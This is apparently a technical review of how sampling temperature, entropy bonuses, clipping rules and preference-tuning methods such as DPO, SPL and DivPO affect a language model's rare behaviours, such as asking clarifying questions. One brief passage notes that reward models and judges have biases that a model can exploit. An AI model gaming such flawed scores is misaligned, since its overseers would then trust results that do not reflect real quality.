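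Selective bonuses are more promising when the clarifying question depends on four tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. TRE would include all four in its bonus. If it doubled the probability of each, the whole sequence would become 16 times as likely.

Some methods do not rely on token probability. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) instead uses the reward, preserving entropy associated with successful rollouts and reducing entropy associated with failed ones. This distinguishes good unusual choices from bad ones, but only after the model has sampled them.

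Hu and colleagues instead try to create variety between whole replies. Their method, Info-GRPO, adds a random number from a small set to the prompt for half the rollouts. It rewards low entropy when the prompt includes a number, and gives a weaker bonus for high entropy when it doesn't. Different numbers can then lead to different solutions without added noise at every token, though the numbers carry no information about what people prefer. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose by 0.2 to 4.0 points over GRPO across four models.

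## Comparisons of clipping ranges and other ways to keep entropy up

Higher temperatures, entropy bonuses and clip-higher all raise entropy. Developers use them because they believe a model with more entropy left can keep improving for longer. Much of the support for this belief comes from Cui and colleagues, who conclude from their fitted curve that training improves performance by using up entropy.

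### Accuracy can rise while entropy stays level

Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain, according to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

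The fit between entropy and accuracy is close, but two quantities that both change steadily during training will fit some smooth curve whether or not one causes the other. A better test is to hold entropy constant. If accuracy rises only because entropy falls, it should then stop rising.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, proposed keeping entropy up with an adaptive coefficient for the entropy bonus. The bonus applies only while entropy is below a target. The coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each step when entropy is below the target and shrinks by the same amount when it is above.

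In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, setting the target to the model's entropy before training, 0.37. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered and then fluctuated around the target. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, whose entropy fell to 0.02. Accuracy can therefore rise without a lasting drop in entropy, but keeping entropy near the target barely improved accuracy.

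### Covariance, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. If a small update changes each logit by Δz, the entropy of the next-token distribution changes by roughly

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p(a), Δz_a)

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that are already likely. Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens lead to success or unlikely ones lead to failure, and rises in the opposite cases. In the paper's runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

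A small share of tokens accounts for much of it. To find them, the trainer gives each sampled token a score:

(ln p − batch average of ln p) · (A − batch average of A)

Clip-Cov leaves a few high-scoring tokens out of the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings, in which the trainer randomly picks 2 in every 10,000 tokens from those that score between 1 and 5. KL-Cov instead applies a KL penalty to the highest-scoring tokens, which discourages their probabilities from moving away from their values at sampling time. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to the top 0.02% of tokens with a coefficient of 1.

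When entropy is 0.3, Clip-Cov mostly keeps training from lowering the probability of unlikely tokens in failed replies. The average of ln p is then about −0.3, and suppose the average advantage is zero. A token that the model was certain of has a score of 0.3 times its advantage, which reaches 1 only if the advantage exceeds 3.3. A token with a probability of 1% in a failed reply with an advantage of −1 has a score of 4.3.

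An opening word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would score 8.9 in the same failed reply, which is above Clip-Cov's range but high enough for KL-Cov's penalty to apply. In a successful reply its score would be negative, and neither method would affect its update. Both methods may slow the disappearance of a rare behaviour, but they don't directly make it more likely.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both outperformed GRPO and clip-higher on average in results that the original team published in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for an open training library. On Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks was 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with clip-higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. Clip-higher raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 35.6% but lowered it on the easier MATH-500 from 84.2% to 77.2%.

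Other teams have since compared the same methods. The table shows the change in average maths accuracy relative to GRPO, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Model | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| verl | Qwen2.5-32B | +1.4 | +4.5 | +6.4 |
| *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* | Qwen2.5-14B | – | −1.7 | – |
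| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | Qwen2.5-3B | – | +3.3 | −1.1 |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | Qwen2.5-7B | – | −3.1 | +4.0 |

The only consistent gains are in the original team's own tests. The last two rows are especially noisy because they come from one training run per method and one attempt per question. Getting one more AIME question right raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

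The Clip-Cov run in the last row also broke down. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. (The results table in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* gives 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint and doesn't explain the difference.) Replies ran to the length limit, and the share that contained a final boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly all rollouts fail, most groups have no gradient, and Clip-Cov can't supply one because it only removes updates.

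### Accuracy, pass@64 and final entropy

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 19 versions of the same training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows a selection. All runs used four updates per batch unless the table lists a different number.

| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, both bounds at 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
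| Upper bound loosened to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower bound loosened to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower bound tightened to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
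| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Across all 19 versions, the rank correlation between final entropy and average accuracy is −0.06, and between final entropy and pass@64 it is 0.72. Runs that kept more entropy thus tended to solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts but were no more accurate on a typical attempt. The sweep of clipping bounds by Park and colleagues showed the same pattern.

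Compared with GRPO, clip-higher solved more problems on AMC 2023, MATH-500 and Minerva, but one fewer on each of the two AIME competitions, which have the hardest problems.

Clip-higher also made the model worse at programming, which was not part of its training. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 12.4% after GRPO and 5.9% after clip-higher. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) differed much less, at 34.6% and 32.4%, so the model could still solve nearly as many problems but did so less reliably. Added randomness could have this effect, because one wrong token can break a program.

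Making only one update per batch preserved pass@64 slightly better than clip-higher did. Extra updates made entropy fall faster with equal clipping bounds and rise faster with clip-higher.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* supports the distinction between accuracy and pass@64. One of its six methods, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training. GTPO still reached 61.0% accuracy on MATH-500 with the 3B model and 71.0% with the 7B model, both within 3 points of GRPO. But pass@64 fell from 92.8% before training to 85.6% for the 3B model, and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the 7B model. No other method with a reported figure lowered pass@64 nearly as much.

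The study also sorted correct solutions by strategy and estimated how many strategies each model still used. GTPO kept the fewest at both sizes, and methods that kept more tended to have a higher pass@64. This link is only suggestive, because the comparison covered six methods at one size and five at the other. Among the methods that did not drive entropy to zero, the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy or by pass@64.

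### Most of the narrowing comes from successes

The last two rows of Jin and colleagues' table support their explanation of entropy collapse. Training only on tokens with non-negative advantages produced the lowest entropy in the study and left pass@64 below its value before training, while training only on those with non-positive advantages produced the highest entropy.

This fits the explanation in *STARE* that successes mostly reinforce tokens that are already likely. When likely tokens fail, they lose probability, and the other tokens gain it roughly in proportion to the probability they already have. A clarifying question that starts at 1 in 10,000 therefore gains only about one ten-thousandth of the probability that a failed guess loses. The rest goes mainly to other guesses, so the high entropy of the failures-only run doesn't mean that rare behaviour became common.

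Jin and colleagues propose adjusting the weight of positive-advantage tokens, raising it when entropy is above a target and lowering it when entropy is below that target. This gave the highest average accuracy in the study, 45.7%, with a pass@64 of 73.2%. But the weight starts at zero, so training would not reinforce a clarifying question that appeared and succeeded in the first batch.

They also tried ignoring a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens. Average accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov, which chooses the tokens by covariance, but Clip-Cov's pass@64 was 2.7 points higher.

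### Why extra weight on uncertain tokens can speed up collapse

Some methods give larger advantages to tokens at uncertain positions, where the model has a real choice. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* explains why this can backfire. It derives the effect of a token's update on entropy, which is roughly proportional to

−A · p(1 − p) · (ln p + H)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and the more likely one is rewarded. Reinforcing that token lowers entropy about 100 times as much when its probability is 0.8 as when it is 0.99. Giving extra weight to uncertain positions therefore amplifies whatever change in entropy is already under way. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, once entropy had started to fall, it fell faster with two such methods than with GRPO. Jin and colleagues also found that this kind of weighting led to slightly lower final entropy than GRPO, but average accuracy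 was 45.5%, the second highest of their 19 runs.

The same paper disputes the usefulness of Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate. On three models, the estimate's correlation with the actual change in entropy was between 0 and 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for the new formula. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that covariance predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 cases, with a correlation of 0.97, but it used the measured change in every logit between two saved checkpoints. The estimate used during training instead pools sampled tokens from different prompts as if they had the same entropy. The covariance equation is sound, but the pooled estimate poorly predicts how individual updates change entropy.

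The paper's own method, STEER, multiplies each token's update by a weight between 0.7 and 1, with lower weights for tokens expected to change entropy more. STEER scored 48.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 45.2% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 44.2% and 42.9% for GRPO. OPO, which changes the reward baseline and does not specifically target entropy, came second on the 7B model with 46.4%.

STEER damps large rises in entropy as well as large falls. Reinforcing a very unlikely token can raise entropy sharply, so STEER could weaken the update on a rare success by up to 30%.

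### Starting models and clipped words

The benefit of a looser upper bound may depend on the starting model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both base versions and aligned versions that had already been through post-training. Raising the bound from 0.20 to 0.28 had little effect on the base models' entropy and reduced their accuracy. In the aligned models, it slowed the fall in entropy and consistently improved accuracy.

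They point out that clipping affected only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens, so the bound had little effect. However, *DAPO* reported a clear rise in entropy with clip-higher on a base model. The number of updates per batch may matter as much as the starting model, because it determines how far the probability ratios can move before the next rollouts.

When they varied the bound between 0.20 and 0.32 on the aligned models, the 4B model did best at 0.32 and the 8B model at 0.28. They suggest a "scaling law" between the bound and performance for small models, but one small model is too little evidence for a law.

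These experiments also provide little evidence about very rare openings, because the sampler kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 99%. In the worked example for temperature, the preferred token has a probability of 0.001, so this sampler would never have produced it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* used a stricter cutoff of 95%.

The words that were clipped give some support for a looser bound. With a bound of 0.20, clipping mainly affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can change the direction of the reasoning. With a bound of 0.28, there was less clipping, and it mainly affected common words such as "is" and "the".

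In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern while training DeepSeek-R1-7B to reason within 4,000 tokens. Clipping affected about 1% of tokens, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". When they raised the upper clipping bound, entropy fell at first and then rose. They compared the entropy and reply length of runs with and without the higher bound, but not the accuracy.

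Transition words also did not become more frequent in the finished model, whose training combined the higher bound with several other changes. On AIME 2024, the number of transition words per reply fell from 207 to 51, but the average reply also shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, so the rate stayed at about 16 per 1,000 tokens.

### What developers chose for full training runs

Results from a finished model show that a combination of settings worked, but not how much each one contributed. He et al. trained the Skywork-OR1 32B model at T = 1, with an adaptive entropy coefficient, one update per batch and no KL penalty, and its average score across two AIME competitions and LiveCodeBench rose by 15 points.

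These choices were based on separate comparisons. At T = 0.6, entropy started low on maths problems and soon became low on programming problems. T = 1 gave lower accuracy early in training but larger gains later. The KL penalty held back progress in the later stages. Larger batches and groups barely affected entropy, while extra updates per batch sped up its collapse. Clip-higher and the adaptive coefficient both slowed that collapse, but entropy still fell faster than with a single update per batch.

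Mistral's developers relied on clip-higher instead. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the company's first reasoning model, describes moving the upper bound between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable. The developers dropped the KL penalty because the policy moved far from the reference model anyway, and they thought keeping a copy of that model didn't justify the computing power. They also found that instructing the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" raised entropy. Changing the instructions can make different replies more likely without flattening every next-token distribution, so it need not add noise.

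*DLER* sets the bound at 0.36 for another model, Nemotron-8B. In the earlier calculation for a token rewarded in every rollout step, this setting would let the token's probability rise from 1 in 10,000 to one half in 28 steps instead of 47, not counting the wait for the token to appear.

All three recipes discard groups of rollouts that earn identical rewards. He et al. argue that, with an entropy bonus, keeping such a group could make training less stable, because the group adds to the entropy term but not to the reward gradient. However, if the model guesses in every rollout for an ambiguous request, discarding the group means that neither the reward nor the entropy bonus acts on that request.

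Before training, the Skywork and Magistral developers also removed problems that their models had never solved in initial checks. Magistral's checks used 16 attempts per problem, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16. This filtering would therefore have removed many problems that the models could solve only rarely, before any of these settings could affect them.

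## Preference-tuning experiments on temperature and diversity

Preference tuning learns only from the replies that people or a reward model compare. It therefore excludes unsampled behaviour automatically, whereas developers have to choose to remove problems that a model never solves. A clarifying question, for example, can affect training only if the model samples it as a candidate reply or a developer adds it from another source.

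### How a rare reply enters the pairs

Developers commonly build preference pairs by sampling several replies to each prompt and scoring them with a reward model. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. DPO then makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive how one small DPO step changes the probability of a reply y:

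change in ln π(y) ∝ d(y) · (w(y) − ŵ(y))

Here d(y) is how often y appears in the pairs, w(y) is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and ŵ(y) is the share that the current policy implies it wins. If y never appears, d(y) is zero and training does not change its probability.

When the pairs come from the model's own samples, d(y) is proportional to the reply's probability, so rare replies are as hard to reinforce as they are with policy gradients. The developer can choose d(y) if the replies come from another source. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so ŵ(y) is 50% for every reply before training. Each pair therefore reinforces a one-in-a-million reply that always wins as strongly as it would a common one.

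The formula wrongly treats replies as independent. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair, a reply similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. On a larger dataset, many preferred replies became less likely, which the researchers attribute partly to such links between replies. So although the pairs need to include a clarifying question, including one doesn't guarantee that it becomes more common.

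UltraFeedback, a dataset used in several of the studies below, has about 60,000 prompts. Sampling five replies per prompt gives 300,000 replies. If every prompt called for a clarifying question and the model asked one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, about 30 replies would contain one. At a probability of one in a million, probably none would. With the token probabilities from the earlier worked example, sampling at T = 1.2 would raise the expected counts from 30 and 0.3 to about 120 and 2.5, including any broken replies.

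### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference model

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate what preference tuning does when people disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers one of two replies. Under the usual model of preferences, in which the gap in reward determines how often a reply wins, the optimum under a KL penalty is

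π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' split to the tenth power. If the two replies are equally likely under the reference model, an 80/20 split (4 to 1) becomes 4^10 to 1, or about 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100.

This amplification nearly eliminates a reply that a minority prefers, but it helps a rare reply that most people prefer. By the same formula, a reply that starts with a probability of one in a million and wins 80% of its comparisons ends with a probability of about 51%.

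Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and closeness to the reference model, separate coefficients:

J(π) = average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy over whole replies, and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average surprise of the policy's replies under the reference model. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. (In the earlier calculation for an entropy bonus, α was only the extra entropy weight on top of the penalty. Here it is the total.) The new optimum is

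π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

This is the DPO optimum at a sequence-level temperature of α/β. The table shows the final probability of one of two competing replies under this formula, with β = 0.1.

| Starting probability | Share of raters who prefer it | DPO (α = 0.1) | SPL (α = 0.2) | SPL (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 in a million | 70% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 37% |
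| 1 in a million | 80% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 99.97% | 98% | 69% |

SPL makes a rare reply more likely when people prefer it only mildly, and less likely when they prefer it strongly. At α = 1, the policy reproduces the split in raters' preferences if the reference model is neutral. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of α worked best in practice.

### Stories, chat replies and repeated attempts at maths

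The first experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct models trained on an existing set of preference pairs about helpful and harmless replies. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model repeatedly wrote about a "Dr. Amelia". Sampling the same model at T = 1.4 gave more variety but also many non-words, such as "felded", and one sample story turned into fragments of code. SPL with α/β = 2 varied the names and relationships with much less garbled text, although one of its sample stories has a muddled second sentence.

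They then sampled 16 replies to each of 500 chat prompts and compared the methods on nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, but it beat every alternative on only six when they added top-k, top-p and min-p sampling. These truncation methods, which need no retraining, therefore achieve some of the same benefit. SPL also needs a separately trained model for each setting of α/β, whereas a developer can change the sampling temperature at any time.

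SPL's quality fell as α rose, but its output never became mostly nonsense, even at a sequence-level temperature of 11. DPO's replies were nearly always incoherent at token-level temperatures above 1.5. The researchers suggest that noisy data may explain some of SPL's decline. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in this dataset. If much of that disagreement is random error, favouring the majority corrects mistakes as well as suppressing minority views.

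Two of the measures are poorly suited to judging rare behaviour. One scored quality by the replies' likelihood under the reference model, so an excellent but unusual reply would score poorly. The other used a language model judge to rate diversity, and its scores fell at the highest temperatures because the judge rated broken text as less diverse.

In the second experiment, they tuned another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and gave it up to 128 attempts at maths problems from GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, which another model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, SPL beat ordinary DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and beat DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. To match ordinary DPO's result, SPL needed 84 attempts rather than 128, or 34% fewer. It needed 106 to match DPO with a raised temperature, or 17% fewer.

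Greater variety helps here because a lower success rate on easy problems matters little when the model gets many attempts. With 128 attempts, a model will still almost certainly solve a problem if its success rate drops from 20% to 10%. But if its success rate on a hard problem rises from 0.5% to 1%, its chance of solving that problem at least once rises from 47% to 72%.

For a single hard problem, needing 84 attempts instead of 128 is equivalent to a success rate about 1.5 times as high. This gain is useful for solutions that already appear about once in a hundred attempts, but it would only raise the rate of a rarer behaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. Both experiments also used fixed pairs, so they test how SPL spreads probability over replies, not whether it finds new ones.

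### Sampling the candidates at a higher temperature

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) varied how they sampled candidate replies. They drew four replies to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three temperatures, and a reward model chose the best and worst for DPO. In another run, they repeatedly prompted the model for a different reply. Their method, SimpleMix, takes half of the training data from the model and half from other models' replies.

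The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. The benchmark score averages eight tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following.

| Candidates | Win rate | Benchmark score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 24.4% | 60.9 | – |
| Own samples, T = 1 | 26.9% | 60.2 | −9.4 |
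| Own samples, T = 2 | 26.8% | 59.4 | −10.6 |
| Own samples, T = 3 | 26.2% | 58.8 | −10.8 |
| Prompted for variety | 21.4% | 58.3 | −10.8 |
| SimpleMix | 29.4% | 63.1 | −3.4 |

All three measures got worse as the temperature rose. Win rate fell surprisingly little, given that untruncated sampling at T = 3 produces mostly gibberish, so some form of truncation presumably kept the candidates readable. Li and Khashabi also read the varied replies and found that most were worse than ordinary samples. They conclude that diversity doesn't help if it comes from replies with low rewards.

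The outside replies in SimpleMix were of higher quality, and some came from GPT-4, so SimpleMix's advantage doesn't show that variety from outside replies is better than variety from a higher sampling temperature. Mixing in outside pairs worked even better when the researchers kept only the 40% with the highest total reward. Selecting pairs by quality also generally beat selecting those whose two replies differed most, or those to which the model assigned the highest probability. Selecting by probability would discard the replies that a developer needs for a rare behaviour.

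The benefit of outside data depended on the task. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own samples gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on maths prompts and 7.0 points higher on programming prompts than training it on other models' replies, but about 3 points lower on creative writing and personal recommendations. Clarifying questions are more like creative writing and recommendations because they have no single correct form, but neither group of tasks isolates behaviour that the model rarely shows.

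In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower and lower range of temperatures on Gemma-2-9B. They measured consistency by the probability the policy assigned to the tokens in each reply. The model's own samples usually score above 0.9 and other models' replies below 0.6. The reward margin is the difference in reward between the best and worst of five candidates.

| Temperature | Reward margin | Consistency | AlpacaEval win rate |
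|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

A higher temperature hardly changed the average reward. It widened the margin, which gives DPO a clearer contrast to learn from, but it also made the replies less typical of the policy. The win rate peaked at a temperature of 0.7, but AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so differences of one or two points could be chance. All four temperatures are below 1, which makes rare tokens even rarer, so the wider margin reflects more variety among fairly likely replies.

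### Supplying only the opening

A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the first few tokens of each candidate reply, and Gemma wrote the rest. The aim is to combine the higher quality of outside replies with text that the policy is likely to generate.

| Source of candidates | Consistency | Average reward | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 0.91 | 0.147 | 68.4% |
| Qwen alone | 0.54 | 0.151 | 65.8% |
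| Qwen's opening, Gemma's continuation | 0.90 | 0.150 | 71.9% |

Openings of 2 to 10 tokens worked best. In one example, the policy refused to give a specific event when prompted for one. When given the opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail. The reward model scored this reply higher, although the score doesn't show whether the event was real.

When a behaviour depends on the first words of a reply, supplying those words is far more effective than raising the temperature. In the worked example, raising the temperature to 1.5 at only the first position makes the token that leads into a clarifying question 5 times as likely. Supplying that token multiplies its probability by 1,000, to 1. The rest of the reply can then be sampled as usual.

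The outside model must still choose the right opening. If Qwen also tends to guess, its first words will lead Gemma to guess too. When both replies in a pair begin with the same supplied words, the terms for those words cancel in the DPO loss, so training teaches Gemma which continuation is better without making the opening more likely. A developer who wants more clarifying questions therefore has to pair them with replies that begin in the usual way.

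### Choosing rare replies among the good ones

A different approach is to make better use of the rare replies that the model does sample. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduced, builds each pair as follows:

1. The trainer samples a pool of candidates and scores them with a reward model.
2. It collects the candidates whose rewards are close to the highest in the pool, and takes the most unusual of these as the preferred reply.
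3. It collects the candidates whose rewards are close to the lowest, and takes the most common of these as the rejected reply.

The trainer can judge how unusual a reply is by its probability under the model, by how rare its words are in the pool, or by asking another language model.

When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random character descriptions, it named more than 10% of the characters Astrid. Averaged over names, cities and occupations, the number of different values was 24% of the number of valid descriptions. Training on fresh samples from the current model lowered this share to 9% with DPO and raised it to 54% with DivPO. Raising the original model's temperature sharply reduced quality.

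In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. Training used 100 candidates sampled at T = 1 for each of 5,000 titles. With one setting of the reward cutoff, DivPO's words were 75% more varied than DPO's, but its average reward was 6% lower.

DivPO still depends on the model's own samples. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in about 1% of pools of 100 candidates, or about 50 of the 5,000 pools. The usual procedure picks such a reply as the preferred one only if it has the highest reward in its pool. DivPO can pick it if its reward is close to the highest, so more of those 50 appearances would become useful pairs. At a probability of one in a million, the behaviour would probably never appear, in which case the selection rule would make no difference.

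Selecting the least likely of the good replies can also select the reward model's mistakes. In the five-word task, the reward model, ArmoRM, did not penalise lists of the wrong length, so the researchers set those rewards to zero during evaluation. Longer lists have a lower total probability, so a rule that favours improbable replies could push the model towards lists of more than five words.

### Several answers in one reply

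*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but it directly tests whether a higher sampling temperature can replace training for diversity. The method, VPO, trains a model to write three answers in a single reply, so that the model can make the second and third differ from the first. VPO splits the reward into parts, such as one for each source that the model should cite. It then draws many random weightings of these parts, takes the score of the best answer under each weighting, and rewards the set with the average of these scores. Three good answers with different strengths therefore usually earn more than three copies of one answer.

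The researchers trained all the models at T = 1, then sampled them at higher temperatures on two question-answering tasks. MuSiQue requires the model to combine information from several paragraphs, and EUREQA requires it to identify five hidden entities in a chain. The scores are for the best of 30 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Sampling temperature | MuSiQue, GRPO | MuSiQue, VPO | EUREQA, GRPO | EUREQA, VPO |
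|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| 1.0 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| 1.2 | 0.781 | 0.859 | 0.270 | 0.289 |
| 1.5 | 0.788 | 0.865 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

On MuSiQue, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 added about 0.02 to both scores and left the gap between them almost unchanged. On EUREQA, it narrowed the gap from 0.034 to 0.014, which is within measurement uncertainty. The average quality of a single MuSiQue answer barely changed. MuSiQue answers are short, and GRPO had sharply concentrated the model's output distribution, so a temperature of 1.5 may have added little noise.

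On MuSiQue, 30 answers from the untrained model included about 4.0 with distinct reward profiles, but only 0.9 of those reached half the maximum score. After GRPO, 1.3 were distinct and 1.1 of those reached that score. After VPO, the figures were 3.3 and 2.4. VPO thus kept most of the original variety and gave more distinct answers that scored this well, but these counts don't show whether it produced answers that the untrained model would almost never write.

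VPO helped less with preferences. On UltraFeedback, ArmoRM gives separate scores for qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, but these scores had an average correlation of 0.95 in VPO's output. VPO's best answer out of 50 scored 0.776, compared with 0.779 for GRPO, and its average answer scored 0.700, compared with 0.741. If a clarifying question earns no separate score, VPO's training does not favour keeping one among its three answers.

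### When outside replies are worth using

The studies so far favour outside material over higher temperatures, but most of them used that material to improve general quality. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, come closer to addressing behaviour that a model can't yet sample. They trained three models with DPO on either each model's own samples or other models' replies to UltraFeedback prompts. The last two columns give the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points.

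| Model | Before | Own samples | Other models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, before preference tuning | 8.1% | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | −1.6 | +0.2 |

The strongest model learned more from its own samples than from outside replies, but the weakest got worse when trained on its own samples. After Zephyr had trained on outside replies, a second round on its own samples added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on outside replies. Sun and colleagues infer that preference tuning has two stages, in which a model that rarely produces high-reward replies first needs varied examples from elsewhere and later benefits more from refining its own.

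Variety among the outside replies seems to have mattered in the first round. Replies from Llama-3 alone were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's mixture, and they raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points. In the second round they did better than the mixture, adding 8.6 points.

To decide which stage a model is in, the researchers compare its replies with the outside ones and recommend the source that the preference model ranks higher more often. This test predicted the better source in most cases, but it was wrong for Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. The test also compares replies overall, so it can miss a single rare behaviour. Llama-3 would pass easily even if it almost never asked a clarifying question, and for that behaviour it would be in the first stage.

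The same sequence suits a known rare behaviour. A developer can write examples or openings until the model asks clarifying questions in, say, 10% of its replies to ambiguous prompts. Then 41% of groups of five candidates contain at least one such reply, and the rest of the training can use the model's own samples. If the behaviour started at 1 in 10,000, raising the temperature would have to make it 1,000 times more common to reach 10%. A higher temperature is still useful when nobody knows what the missing behaviour looks like, because nobody has to write an example. But the behaviour must already be common enough for a modest increase to matter, and someone or something has to recognise that it is good.

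### Good replies that the reward model underrates

Training usually relies on a reward model to identify preferred behaviour, and most of these experiments also judged success by a reward model or a language-model judge. Li and Khashabi warn that such judges have biases that models can exploit. A high score may therefore reflect a flaw in the judge, as may have happened in the preference task for trust region entropy. Wrongly low scores are harder to notice but just as important for rare behaviour. For example, a reward model trained mainly on comparisons between direct answers may score a clarifying question as a failure to answer.

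Under the usual selection rule, exploration then trains the model away from the behaviour. Whenever the model samples a clarifying question, that question gets the lowest score among the candidates and becomes the rejected reply. In the UltraFeedback calculation, sampling at T = 1.2 would produce about 120 pairs that teach the model not to ask, up from about 30. DivPO offers some protection because it rejects the most common of the low-scoring replies, which would seldom be a clarifying question.

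Outside examples have the same problem if the reward model's scores determine which reply is preferred. A developer who writes clarifying questions by hand can avoid this by labelling the preferred reply in each pair directly. The developer can first score a few of the questions against ordinary guesses to check whether the reward model ranks the questions higher.

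## Counting rare successes before and after training

Counting a rare behaviour before and after training is the most direct way to find out whether training has made it more common. A researcher draws hundreds or thousands of responses to each question from the model before training, does the same after training, and records which questions each version answers correctly at least once. Most of these counts cover maths and programming, where a program can easily check the responses.

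### What a count of zero means

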